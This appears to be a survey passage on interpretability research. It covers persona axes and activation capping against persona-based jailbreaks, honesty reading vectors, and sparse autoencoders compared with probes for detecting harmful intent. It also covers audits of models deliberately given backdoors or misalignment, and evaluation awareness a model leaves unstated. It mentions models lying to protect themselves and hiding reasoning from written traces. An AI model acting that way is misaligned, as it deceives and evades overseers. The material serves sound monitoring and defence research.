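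Other lists of concepts produce different first components, though a first component can still be reproducible across models. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) ran PCA on 385 trait representations built differently. PC1 accounted for 37% of the variance and tracked intellectual refinement and competence, while PC2 accounted for 22% and tracked warmth. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) used 171 emotion vectors. PC1 ran from cheerful to terrified and accounted for 26.7% of the variance, close to the roughly 27% in the original study.

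Lu and colleagues named each component after looking at the characters at its two ends. The names for PC3 are tentative.

| Component | Gemma | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC1 | Role-playing to assistant-like | Role-playing to assistant-like | Role-playing to assistant-like |
| PC2 | Informal to systematic | Collective to individual | Collective to individual |
| PC3 | Solitary to relational | Empathetic to blunt | Passionate to robotic |

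Agreement between models falls quickly after PC1. The correlation between Qwen and Llama is 0.89 on PC2 and 0.56 on PC3, and Gemma's PC3 is almost unrelated to either model's. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), a philosophical paper on which parts of a language model could count as a mind, cites the small number of components needed to explain most of the variance as evidence of a structured persona space. But that number also depends on which characters are in the list, and explaining 70% of the variance in Llama took 19 components.

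### Drift, harmful replies and capping

For most of their later experiments, Lu and colleagues replaced PC1 with a direction they call the Assistant Axis. It is the default assistant's average activation minus the average over fully role-played characters. At the middle layer, its cosine similarity with PC1 is above 0.71.

They first used the axis to track conversations of up to 15 turns in which other language models played the users. The tested models stayed near the assistant's usual range when users wanted help with code, and mostly stayed there when users wanted help with writing. They moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. Projections onto PC1 showed a similar pattern.

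The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, which suggests that "drift" is not simply a gradual slide. The message explained only about 10% of the variation in the change from the previous reply. Requests for checklists and technical explanations kept replies near the assistant end, while emotional disclosures and requests for a particular literary voice moved them away. A monitor based on the axis could therefore flag a harmless request for a poem.

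To test the link with harm, Lu and colleagues had models answer an unrelated question in character and then asked a harmful one, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack. The first reply's position on the axis correlated with the rate of harmful second replies at 0.39 to 0.52, accounting for 15% to 27% of the variation. First replies near the assistant end were rarely followed by harmful ones. But distance from that end did not determine the outcome, since the angel and demon personas were about equally far from the assistant and the demon gave more harmful replies.

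The researchers then limited how far activations could move, a method they call activation capping:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the Assistant Axis as a unit vector and τ is the lowest score allowed. If τ is 5 and an activation scores 3, the formula adds 2v, which raises the score to 5. An activation that scores 7 stays as it is.

Persona-based jailbreaks are prompts that get around a model's safety training by assigning it a harmful character. Capping 8 layers of Qwen or 16 layers of Llama cut harmful replies to these prompts by nearly 60%. The jailbreaks originally succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models, so a 60% cut would still leave about 26% to 35% successful. Scores on four tests of general ability did not fall overall. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and τ using these same jailbreak and ability tests, which makes the results look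 somewhat better than they are. In replays of a few long conversations, capping also stopped models from encouraging a user's delusions or suicidal thoughts.

Capping along PC1 reduced harmful replies less than capping along the difference between averages. In Llama 3.1 70B, which is closely related to one of the main models, PC1 did not clearly separate assistant-like characters from the rest, and the default assistant did not lie at either end. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend the difference between averages, which requires knowing which replies came from the default assistant. PCA was useful for finding the direction, but the labelled contrast measured it more reliably. The abstract of the ICML version no longer describes the *Assistant Axis* as the leading component of persona space.

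Later studies have adopted similar axes, including *Many Are My Names* (2026), which uses one to test persona latents from a sparse dictionary. Others suggest that a single axis misses part of what goes wrong. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) examined a Qwen3 model after fine-tuning on insecure code, using the participation ratio:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + ...)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + ...)

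The λs are the variances along the principal components. Two components with variances of 5 and 5 give a ratio of 2, while variances of 9 and 1 give 1.2. The ratio for prompted personas was lower after the fine-tuning, especially near the output. The fine-tuning changed the shape of the persona space, which a score on one fixed axis would not show.

### Instructions to be honest or dishonest

Three years earlier, in *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) used instructions to control what varied. They told a chat model to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest person, then gave it the same true statement in both cases. They subtracted one activation from the other at each token and took PC1 of the differences as a "reading vector" for honesty. As in pair-difference PCA for truth, the topic of the statement cancels within each pair.

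One detail of the method is essential. PCA subtracts the average, so if every difference were "honest minus dishonest", it would remove the very shift that the instructions cause. Zou and colleagues therefore reverse the order in every second pair. Suppose the instructions shift activations by 4 along an honesty direction, and the differences otherwise have a variance of 1 along that direction and 9 along another:

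| Order of subtraction | Variance along honesty | Variance along the other direction |
|---|---|---|
| Always honest minus dishonest | 1 | 9 |
| Reversed in every second pair | 16 + 1 = 17 | 9 |

PC1 is the honesty direction only in the second case. Reversing the order this way requires knowing which instruction produced each activation, so the instructions serve as labels. With these labels, averaging the differences would recover the direction without PCA.

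The reading vector distinguished the two instructions with over 90% accuracy on new examples. A direction that only detected the word "dishonest" in the prompt could do the same, so tests without such an instruction are more relevant. Zou and colleagues show examples in which the score rises when a model lies to protect itself, but it also rises when the model merely discusses whether a lie would arouse suspicion. They leave a full evaluation to later work.

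For concepts such as truthfulness or happiness, Zou and colleagues paired unlabelled texts at random, without opposing instructions, and added a prompt such as "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is". The prompt helped make the concept salient, and leaving it out greatly reduced accuracy on a task about which of two situations is more pleasant. They used labels to choose the sign and the layer. On six datasets with DeBERTa, the method averaged 82%, compared with 69% for CCS, although the prompts differed.

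Even so, a small fraction of runs did much worse than average. Zou and colleagues attribute this to PC1 capturing superficial features that happened to vary in their small samples, usually 5 to 128 texts or pairs. Lu and colleagues average over 1,200 replies, which makes such accidents less likely.

Reading vectors were also less effective than direct contrasts when Zou and colleagues used them to make models more truthful. Adding the honesty vector raised accuracy on TruthfulQA from 31.0% to 34.1% in LLaMA-2-Chat-7B and from 35.9% to 42.4% in LLaMA-2-Chat-13B. Using a new difference in activations between truthful and untruthful instructions for each question raised accuracy to 47.9% and 54.0%, but took more than three times as much computation.

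## Sparse dictionaries against labelled probes and in audits

Lu and colleagues could name the top few persona components by looking at the characters at each end. A sparse dictionary returns thousands of directions, sometimes about a million, so a rare property such as deception can get its own direction even if it contributes little to the variance. But that direction is hard to find among the others. In most published tests, researchers used labelled examples to find it, and a probe trained on the same examples usually did better than the dictionary direction.

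### The sparse autoencoder and its objective

Researchers usually learn a sparse dictionary with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rebuilds each activation from a few learned directions. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, describe the design used in Gemma Scope, an open collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models. An encoder first computes a value for each latent:

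a = JumpReLU(x·W_enc + b_enc)

Here x is the activation, and W_enc and b_enc are learned weights. JumpReLU sets a latent's value to zero if it falls below a learned threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged. A decoder then adds up the directions of the active latents:

x̂ = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + ... + b_dec

Each d is a latent's direction, and b_dec is a constant. Training adjusts all of these weights to minimise

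loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of active latents)

averaged over activations from a large collection of text. The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version. The second charges a price λ for each latent that is active. Nothing in the loss refers to truth, harm or any other property that a user might want to detect.

### Why rare features save little error

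Suppose a feature is present in a fraction f of activations and adds m units along its own direction whenever it is present. Without a latent for this feature, the reconstruction has a squared error of m² each time, or fm² on average. A latent that captures the feature exactly removes this error from the loss.

| Feature | Frequency f | Size m | Error saved, fm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format, such as a bulleted list | 0.3 | 2 | 1.2 |
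| Deception, in ordinary text | 0.0005 | 6 | 0.018 |
| Deception, in text chosen to contain more of it | 0.05 | 6 | 1.8 |

In ordinary text, the format latent reduces error about 67 times as much as the deception latent does, although deception moves the activation three times as far. To match the format latent's reduction of 1.2, a feature as rare as deception would need a size of about 49. Changing the training text makes a large difference because the reduction is proportional to the feature's frequency.

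The calculation assumes that the features lie in perpendicular directions, always have the same size and have no other latent that partly covers them. It also leaves out two parts of the loss. The constant b_dec can absorb a feature's average, which reduces the saving to f(1 − f)m², the same expression as for variance in PCA. For the format feature, that is 0.84. The price of active latents also matters. Ignoring the constant, the net saving is

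f(m² − λ)

With λ = 1, this is 0.9 for format and 0.0175 for deception in ordinary text, so a dictionary with enough latents would include both. With λ = 5, it would drop the format feature but keep the deception feature. A high λ disfavors features that are common but weak.

This is an advantage over PCA, where a common format can push deception out of the top component. In a dictionary, deception mainly competes with other rare features for the last available latents.

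*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained dictionaries on artificial activations built from known features. The dictionaries explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the features. According to a survey by Shi and colleagues, the data contained 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, and the dictionaries had 3,200 latents, enough for one per feature. A feature counted as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent exceeded 0.8. In the two designs with the lowest recovery, almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

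Recovery depended on the dictionary's design as well as on how common each feature was. Other designs recovered up to 43% of the features on the same data. When every feature was equally common, one design recovered 99.9% of them and another recovered 0.03%. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary contains a particular feature.

### Splitting and absorption

Even a common feature may be divided among several narrower latents, such as separate latents for harmful requests about drugs, weapons and fraud. This is called feature splitting, and the number of pieces can depend on the size of the dictionary. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but reproduce a layer's computation instead of its activations. The transcoders used more latents when more were available. By contrast, a method that splits the model's weights into components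 found roughly 6,500 to 7,000 of them, whether it started with half or four times the standard number.

Absorption occurs because each active latent incurs a penalty λ. Suppose a harmful request adds 3 units along one direction, and a request about explosives adds 4 along a perpendicular one. A harmful request about explosives then has the activation (3, 4). Separate latents for harm and explosives can reconstruct this activation exactly, with a total penalty of 2λ. A single latent with direction (0.6, 0.8) and value 5 can also reconstruct it exactly, with a penalty of λ.

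Training therefore favours an explosives latent that includes the harm direction, and a general harm latent that stays off on requests about explosives. The general latent would look like a harm detector in most examples, but a monitor that relied on it would miss those requests.

### A comparison on 113 datasets

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested dictionaries on 113 yes/no classification tasks, mostly using Gemma-2-9B. The tasks included judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a headline appeared on the front page and whether an athlete plays basketball. The Gemma Scope dictionaries had 16,000, 131,000 or a million latents.

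Someone still has to choose among these latents, and Kantamneni and colleagues used labels to do so. For each task, they found the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes and trained a probe on them. They compared this probe with five ordinary classifiers trained on the full activations.

With so many dictionaries and settings, one could beat the ordinary classifiers by luck. To control for this, the researchers simulated a user who tries every available method and keeps the one with the best validation score. They then measured whether adding dictionary probes to the options improved the user's score on fresh test data.

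With plenty of balanced data, the imitated user chose a dictionary probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected more benefit in difficult conditions, because a probe that uses only a few meaningful latents should be less able to fit noise. They reduced the training data to as few as two examples and varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. They also flipped up to half of the labels in a direct comparison with logistic regression. Dictionary probes gave no meaningful average gain in any of these conditions.

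They also generalised poorly. A single latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 99%, but its AUROC fell to 64% when the researchers translated the sentences into French. They then translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the latent was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. Its automatically generated description, "mentions of living rooms", did not mention this limit.

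An earlier Anthropic study found a slight advantage for dictionary probes on one dataset. That study used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, while most of Kantamneni and colleagues' probes used only the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues tried the same approach, then gave the ordinary probes a comparable way to use the whole prompt.

| Comparison | Datasets on which the dictionary probe won |
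|---|---|
| Both kinds of probe read the last token | 2.2% |
| Dictionary probe reads the whole prompt, ordinary probe reads the last token | 19.6% |
| Both kinds can use either approach | 8.7% |

Most of the apparent improvement came from reading more tokens. The team's blog post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* describes this as a pattern in which promising SAE results disappeared once the researchers found a strong enough alternative.

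### Latents that exposed confounds

Dictionaries were more useful for finding out what a dataset's labels actually measured. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that distinguished human writing from ChatGPT text with an AUROC of 82% but was mainly active on full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. In another task, a latent for strings of numbers identified headlines published during the Obama administration with an AUROC of 78%.

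The researchers later found the punctuation problem without a dictionary, by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and looking at where it was most active. Dictionaries still made the search more convenient, since public websites already list descriptions and examples for many latents. But those descriptions can be wrong. One latent identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 98.9%, while its description referred to the names of researchers and scientific authors.

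A latent for ungrammatical text pointed to errors in the labels of CoLA, a standard grammar dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues asked three language models to judge 1,000 of its sentences, and the majority vote disagreed with 25% of the original labels. On the apparently mislabelled sentences, the single latent was more accurate than both the ordinary probe and a probe on 128 latents. This suggests that using only one latent can reduce how much label noise a classifier learns, although dictionaries brought no benefit on average when labels were noisy.

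### Harmful intent under new jailbreaks

In work published in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether dictionaries could detect harmful requests disguised in unfamiliar ways. They used a chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The training set contained harmful requests from HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, some with jailbreak text added. It also included harmless requests about harmful text, such as counting its words. The final test used different datasets, jailbreaks and harmless requests, such as repeating harmful text in capital letters.

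A linear probe trained on labels had an AUROC of 100% on familiar kinds of prompts and 99.9% on unfamiliar ones. The best single latent did much worse and could not fit the training data. A probe on about 20 latents fit the training data and was nearly perfect on familiar prompts, but it transferred less well to the new jailbreaks. Smith and colleagues had expected it to transfer better, because they thought a probe on a few meaningful latents would pick up fewer accidental patterns than one on the whole activation.

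The dictionary itself caused part of the loss. Probes trained on the activations as rebuilt by the dictionary, using all of its latents, scored only about 0.002 lower than ordinary probes on familiar test prompts, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. The dictionary had therefore discarded information that mattered for the new jailbreaks.

The original dictionary was trained on general text that included no conversations written by the chat model. Fine-tuning it on such conversations closed about half of the gap to the linear probe. The formula fm² predicts some improvement, because features specific to chat become more frequent in the training data. Smith and colleagues also trained dictionaries from scratch on chat data, but this did not help noticeably more than fine-tuning.

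One of the best latents in an early version of the experiment responded to question marks. The harmless prompts, from Alpaca, included questions, while every harmful prompt was an instruction, so a question mark indicated a harmless prompt. The team cleaned up this and other differences in format before training the final probes. The cleanup also helped the linear probe, which would presumably have relied on the same differences.

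Smith and colleagues could not determine why the latents failed. Harmful intent may be a mixture of many concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would not represent it with a few latents. Or the model may represent it simply and the dictionary may have missed it. Either way, a user who needs a detector is worse off. The team reduced its work on improving SAEs.

### Answerable questions

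*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) reports more mixed results from a search for latents that track whether a model can answer a question from the information it has. The researchers used 2,000 labelled examples from SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short passages, to select the most predictive latents in a Gemma 2 dictionary. On other SQuAD questions, the best latents were about 80% accurate, compared with about 90% for a linear probe.

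The researchers then tested the latents and the linear probe on other kinds of unanswerable question. Several latents and the linear probe did well at layer 31, but much worse at layer 20, on equations containing a variable whose value the prompt did not give. A few latents matched the linear probe on IDK, a dataset similar to SQuAD. Some latents did well on questions about the age of a named person, either a celebrity or someone unknown, but the linear probe did badly. The latents did badly on yes/no questions about passages.

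The dictionary often contained a better latent than the one the researchers had selected. At layer 20, a search using labels from each dataset found good latents for the yes/no questions, equations and celebrities, but they were not the latents that had worked best on SQuAD. Combining several of the SQuAD latents improved accuracy on SQuAD, but on the other datasets the combination did no better than the best single latent. Labels from one setting did not reliably select a latent for the general property, and the dictionary may not have contained one.

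### Bad directions and the encoder

An SAE can fail because its directions are wrong or because its encoder picks the wrong latents. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) separated these causes with artificial data in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*. They trained dictionaries on some combinations of features and tested them on new combinations. For example, the training data might pair feature 1 with feature 2 and feature 2 with feature 3, but never feature 1 with feature 3.

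An SAE's encoder computes all its latents in a single pass, using a learned rule that may rely on which features usually occur together in the training data. To test this, the researchers replaced the encoder with FISTA, an older algorithm that searches for a sparse combination separately for each activation. FISTA did not close the gap when it used the SAE's own directions, but with the true directions it recovered the features almost perfectly, even in new combinations. The main problem was therefore the directions the SAE had learned.

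Dictionary learning with FISTA, an older method, found better directions when there were few features, but it also failed as their number grew. On real activations from Gemma-2-2B, it beat a common type of SAE on all eight datasets tested. On the much smaller Pythia-70M, it was the only label-free way of representing the activations that did better than probing them directly.

The paper also gives a theoretical reason not to abandon sparse methods. Suppose a model uses a million features, of which 100 are active at a time. Ignoring constant factors, a sparse algorithm needs about

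k·ln(n/k) = 100 × ln(10,000) ≈ 920

dimensions to recover them, where n is the number of features and k the number active. Recovering them all with a linear readout needs about 20,000. A model with 4,096-dimensional activations could fall between the two. In that case, some features would be recoverable in principle but not with linear probes. The near-perfect probe for harmful requests indicates that at least this property was not among them, in the data that Smith and colleagues used.

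### Randomly initialised networks and random dictionaries

A dictionary can also pick up patterns in the data that the model never learned. Researchers can check for this by training a dictionary on a network with random weights. Shi and colleagues report such a test by Karvonen and colleagues (2024), who used a model trained to predict chess moves. The board state gives an independent list of properties that the model should represent, such as which piece stands on which square.

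Karvonen and colleagues measured coverage, which is how well the best single latent detects each property, and board reconstruction, which is how well a set of high-precision latents recovers the whole board.

| Method | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes on the trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Best dictionaries on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Dictionaries on a randomly initialised model | 0.11 | 0.01 |

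The dictionaries found some of what the model had learned, but less than the linear probes did. A second control revealed a confound. At the first layer, where probes found little information about the board, dictionaries still scored 0.52 on board reconstruction. Pieces on their starting squares accounted for this score, which fell to 0.01 when the researchers excluded them. Many pieces stay on their starting squares for a long time, so a latent can predict them without tracking the game.

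*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* applied a different control to language models. It kept the trained model but randomly fixed either the dictionary's directions or the pattern of which latents are active. These dictionaries matched fully trained ones in interpretability scores, which measure how well a written description fits a latent. A high score is therefore little evidence that training found the features the model uses. According to Shi and colleagues' survey, the partly random dictionaries did worse when used to control the model's behaviour on a specific task by changing a few latents.

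The SAE's objective gives a reason to expect a mismatch between the dictionary and the model. Suppose a dataset contains questions and complaints, each in English or French, and the model's later layers read the language and the type of message separately. Two dictionaries can rebuild these activations perfectly:

| Dictionary | Latents | Active for a French complaint | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features | English, French, question, complaint | French and complaint | 2λ |
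| Combinations | English question, French question, English complaint, French complaint | French complaint | λ |

Learning the combinations gives a lower loss, even though the model uses the separate features. Training on more activations of the same kind would not change this, because the activations do not show how later layers use them. The combinations could still be a helpful summary for a human reader. But someone looking for a general complaint detector would have to find and combine two latents, or possibly many more in a real dictionary.

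### Known and unknown names

Changing a latent and observing the model's output can provide the missing evidence. Ferrando and colleagues did this for latents that track whether a model recognises a name. They asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and checked the answers against Wikidata. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

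For each latent, they computed a separation score:

separation = share of known names on which it is active − share of unknown names on which it is active

They reversed the subtraction to find latents for unknown names. To find a general latent, they chose the one whose lowest score across the four kinds of name was highest. They also excluded latents that were active on more than 2% of random text.

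The resulting latents responded to small changes in a name. The latent for known names was active on the film title "12 Angry Men", and the latent for unknown names was active on the invented title "20 Angry Men". The two titles are equally long and use ordinary words, so the latents were probably not just responding to unusual wording.

When Ferrando and colleagues added the "unknown" direction to the activations of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the model refused to answer almost every question about unknown names, and it refused to say where the basketball player LeBron James was born. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it led the model to invent a birth date for a fictional player. As a control, the researchers added random latents at the same strength. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

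These additions were about twice as long as the activation itself, which could disrupt the model in unnatural ways. In a second experiment, which avoids this problem, the researchers changed the weights so that no part of the model could write to the "unknown" direction. Refusals fell sharply, so the model normally uses this direction when it declines to answer.

The dictionary supplied the candidates, but the comparison with Wikidata determined which ones to examine. Although the researchers could have trained an ordinary probe on the same labels, the dictionary added a direction learned from general text in the base model, before the training that taught the chat model to refuse. This supports their view that chat training used a distinction the base model already represented.

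Kantamneni and colleagues list a few other successes. In one, researchers used latents to identify bias in a classifier and remove it. In another, researchers used latents to stop a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text) when little labelled data was available. Each study examined a single example in detail, so these studies do not show how often dictionaries help.

### Search queries and comparisons with the base model

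A user without labelled examples can select candidates by searching their descriptions. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried this with the model's own neurons, which require no dictionary training. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the activations, scaled by how strongly the neuron responds, much as an active latent adds its direction to a reconstruction. An AI agent or a simple text search chose neurons by their descriptions and the passages that activated them most.

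The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labels. They steered the model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. The query replaces the labels, so the user must know what to look for and the descriptions must be accurate.

An auditor looking for hidden behaviour may not know what to search for. Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base version narrows the search to what fine-tuning changed, as with the weight differences used to find backdoors. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron before and after fine-tuning in models with deliberately planted problems, including backdoors and emergent misalignment. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours.

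OpenAI researchers used the same kind of comparison with a sparse dictionary in 2025. They compared activations before and after fine-tuning that had caused emergent misalignment, looked for latents whose activity had increased, and found what they called a "toxic persona" latent. The latent's importance was not apparent from the dictionary alone.

Such a comparison does not separate harmful changes from harmless ones. If fine-tuning also makes a model write shorter answers or use a new format, latents for those properties will change too. A person then has to read examples or intervene on the candidate latents to find out which matter.

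The studies used different information to select their directions:

| Study | Candidates | Information used to select them |
|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Latents | Labelled examples for each task |
| Smith and colleagues | Latents | Prompts labelled harmful or harmless |
| Heindrich and colleagues | Latents | Questions labelled answerable or unanswerable |
| Ferrando and colleagues | Latents | Whether the model's answers matched Wikidata |
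| Shone and Dunlap, detection | Neurons | A search through descriptions and examples |
| Shone and Dunlap, audits | Neurons | Changes caused by fine-tuning |

### Descriptions in place of latents

A newer label-free method replaces the list of latents with written text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026) train two copies of a language model together. One copy describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild it from the description. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction.

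Anthropic used the method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Some descriptions indicated that the model believed it was being evaluated, although its output did not mention this. The researchers checked these findings with other methods. In a separate test, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with access to the descriptions did better than those using other tools, and could succeed without seeing the misaligned model's training data.

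With written descriptions, an auditor doesn't have to choose one latent from thousands, and a description can express combinations that no single latent captures. But the training still rewards reconstruction, not truth or relevance to safety. Leaving out a small, rare feature loses little reward, so the bias towards large and common features may remain. The auditor must also choose which of the many activations in a conversation to read.

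### How laboratories use dictionaries now

Google DeepMind has moved away from trying to fully decompose models. After the harmful-intent project, Smith and colleagues said they would keep using dictionaries, mainly to explore unexpected behaviour and find problems in datasets. They recommended linear probes for monitoring that takes little compute. In December 2025, the team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a broader shift towards problems on which researchers can measure progress directly. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) gave an example from Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model's awareness of being evaluated, where adding a direction to the activations worked better than more complex methods.

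Simple methods are also worth trying first because they take less computation. Shi and colleagues report that training the full Gemma Scope collection took more than 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3, whereas a labelled probe requires one fit per property, which takes little computation. Many users can share a public dictionary, but a company with a new model has to train its own.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) included early work on SAEs for activations averaged over a turn of conversation. Averaging should reduce the variation from individual words, as it did for the persona directions.

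The company's interpretability team has nevertheless changed its main goal, which for years was to explain models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, that the team now focuses on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities include detecting misaligned behaviour that a model does not mention in its written reasoning, and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour after an incident.

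Lindsey says one reason for the change is that the models are getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so people can learn less from its output about how it reached an answer. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
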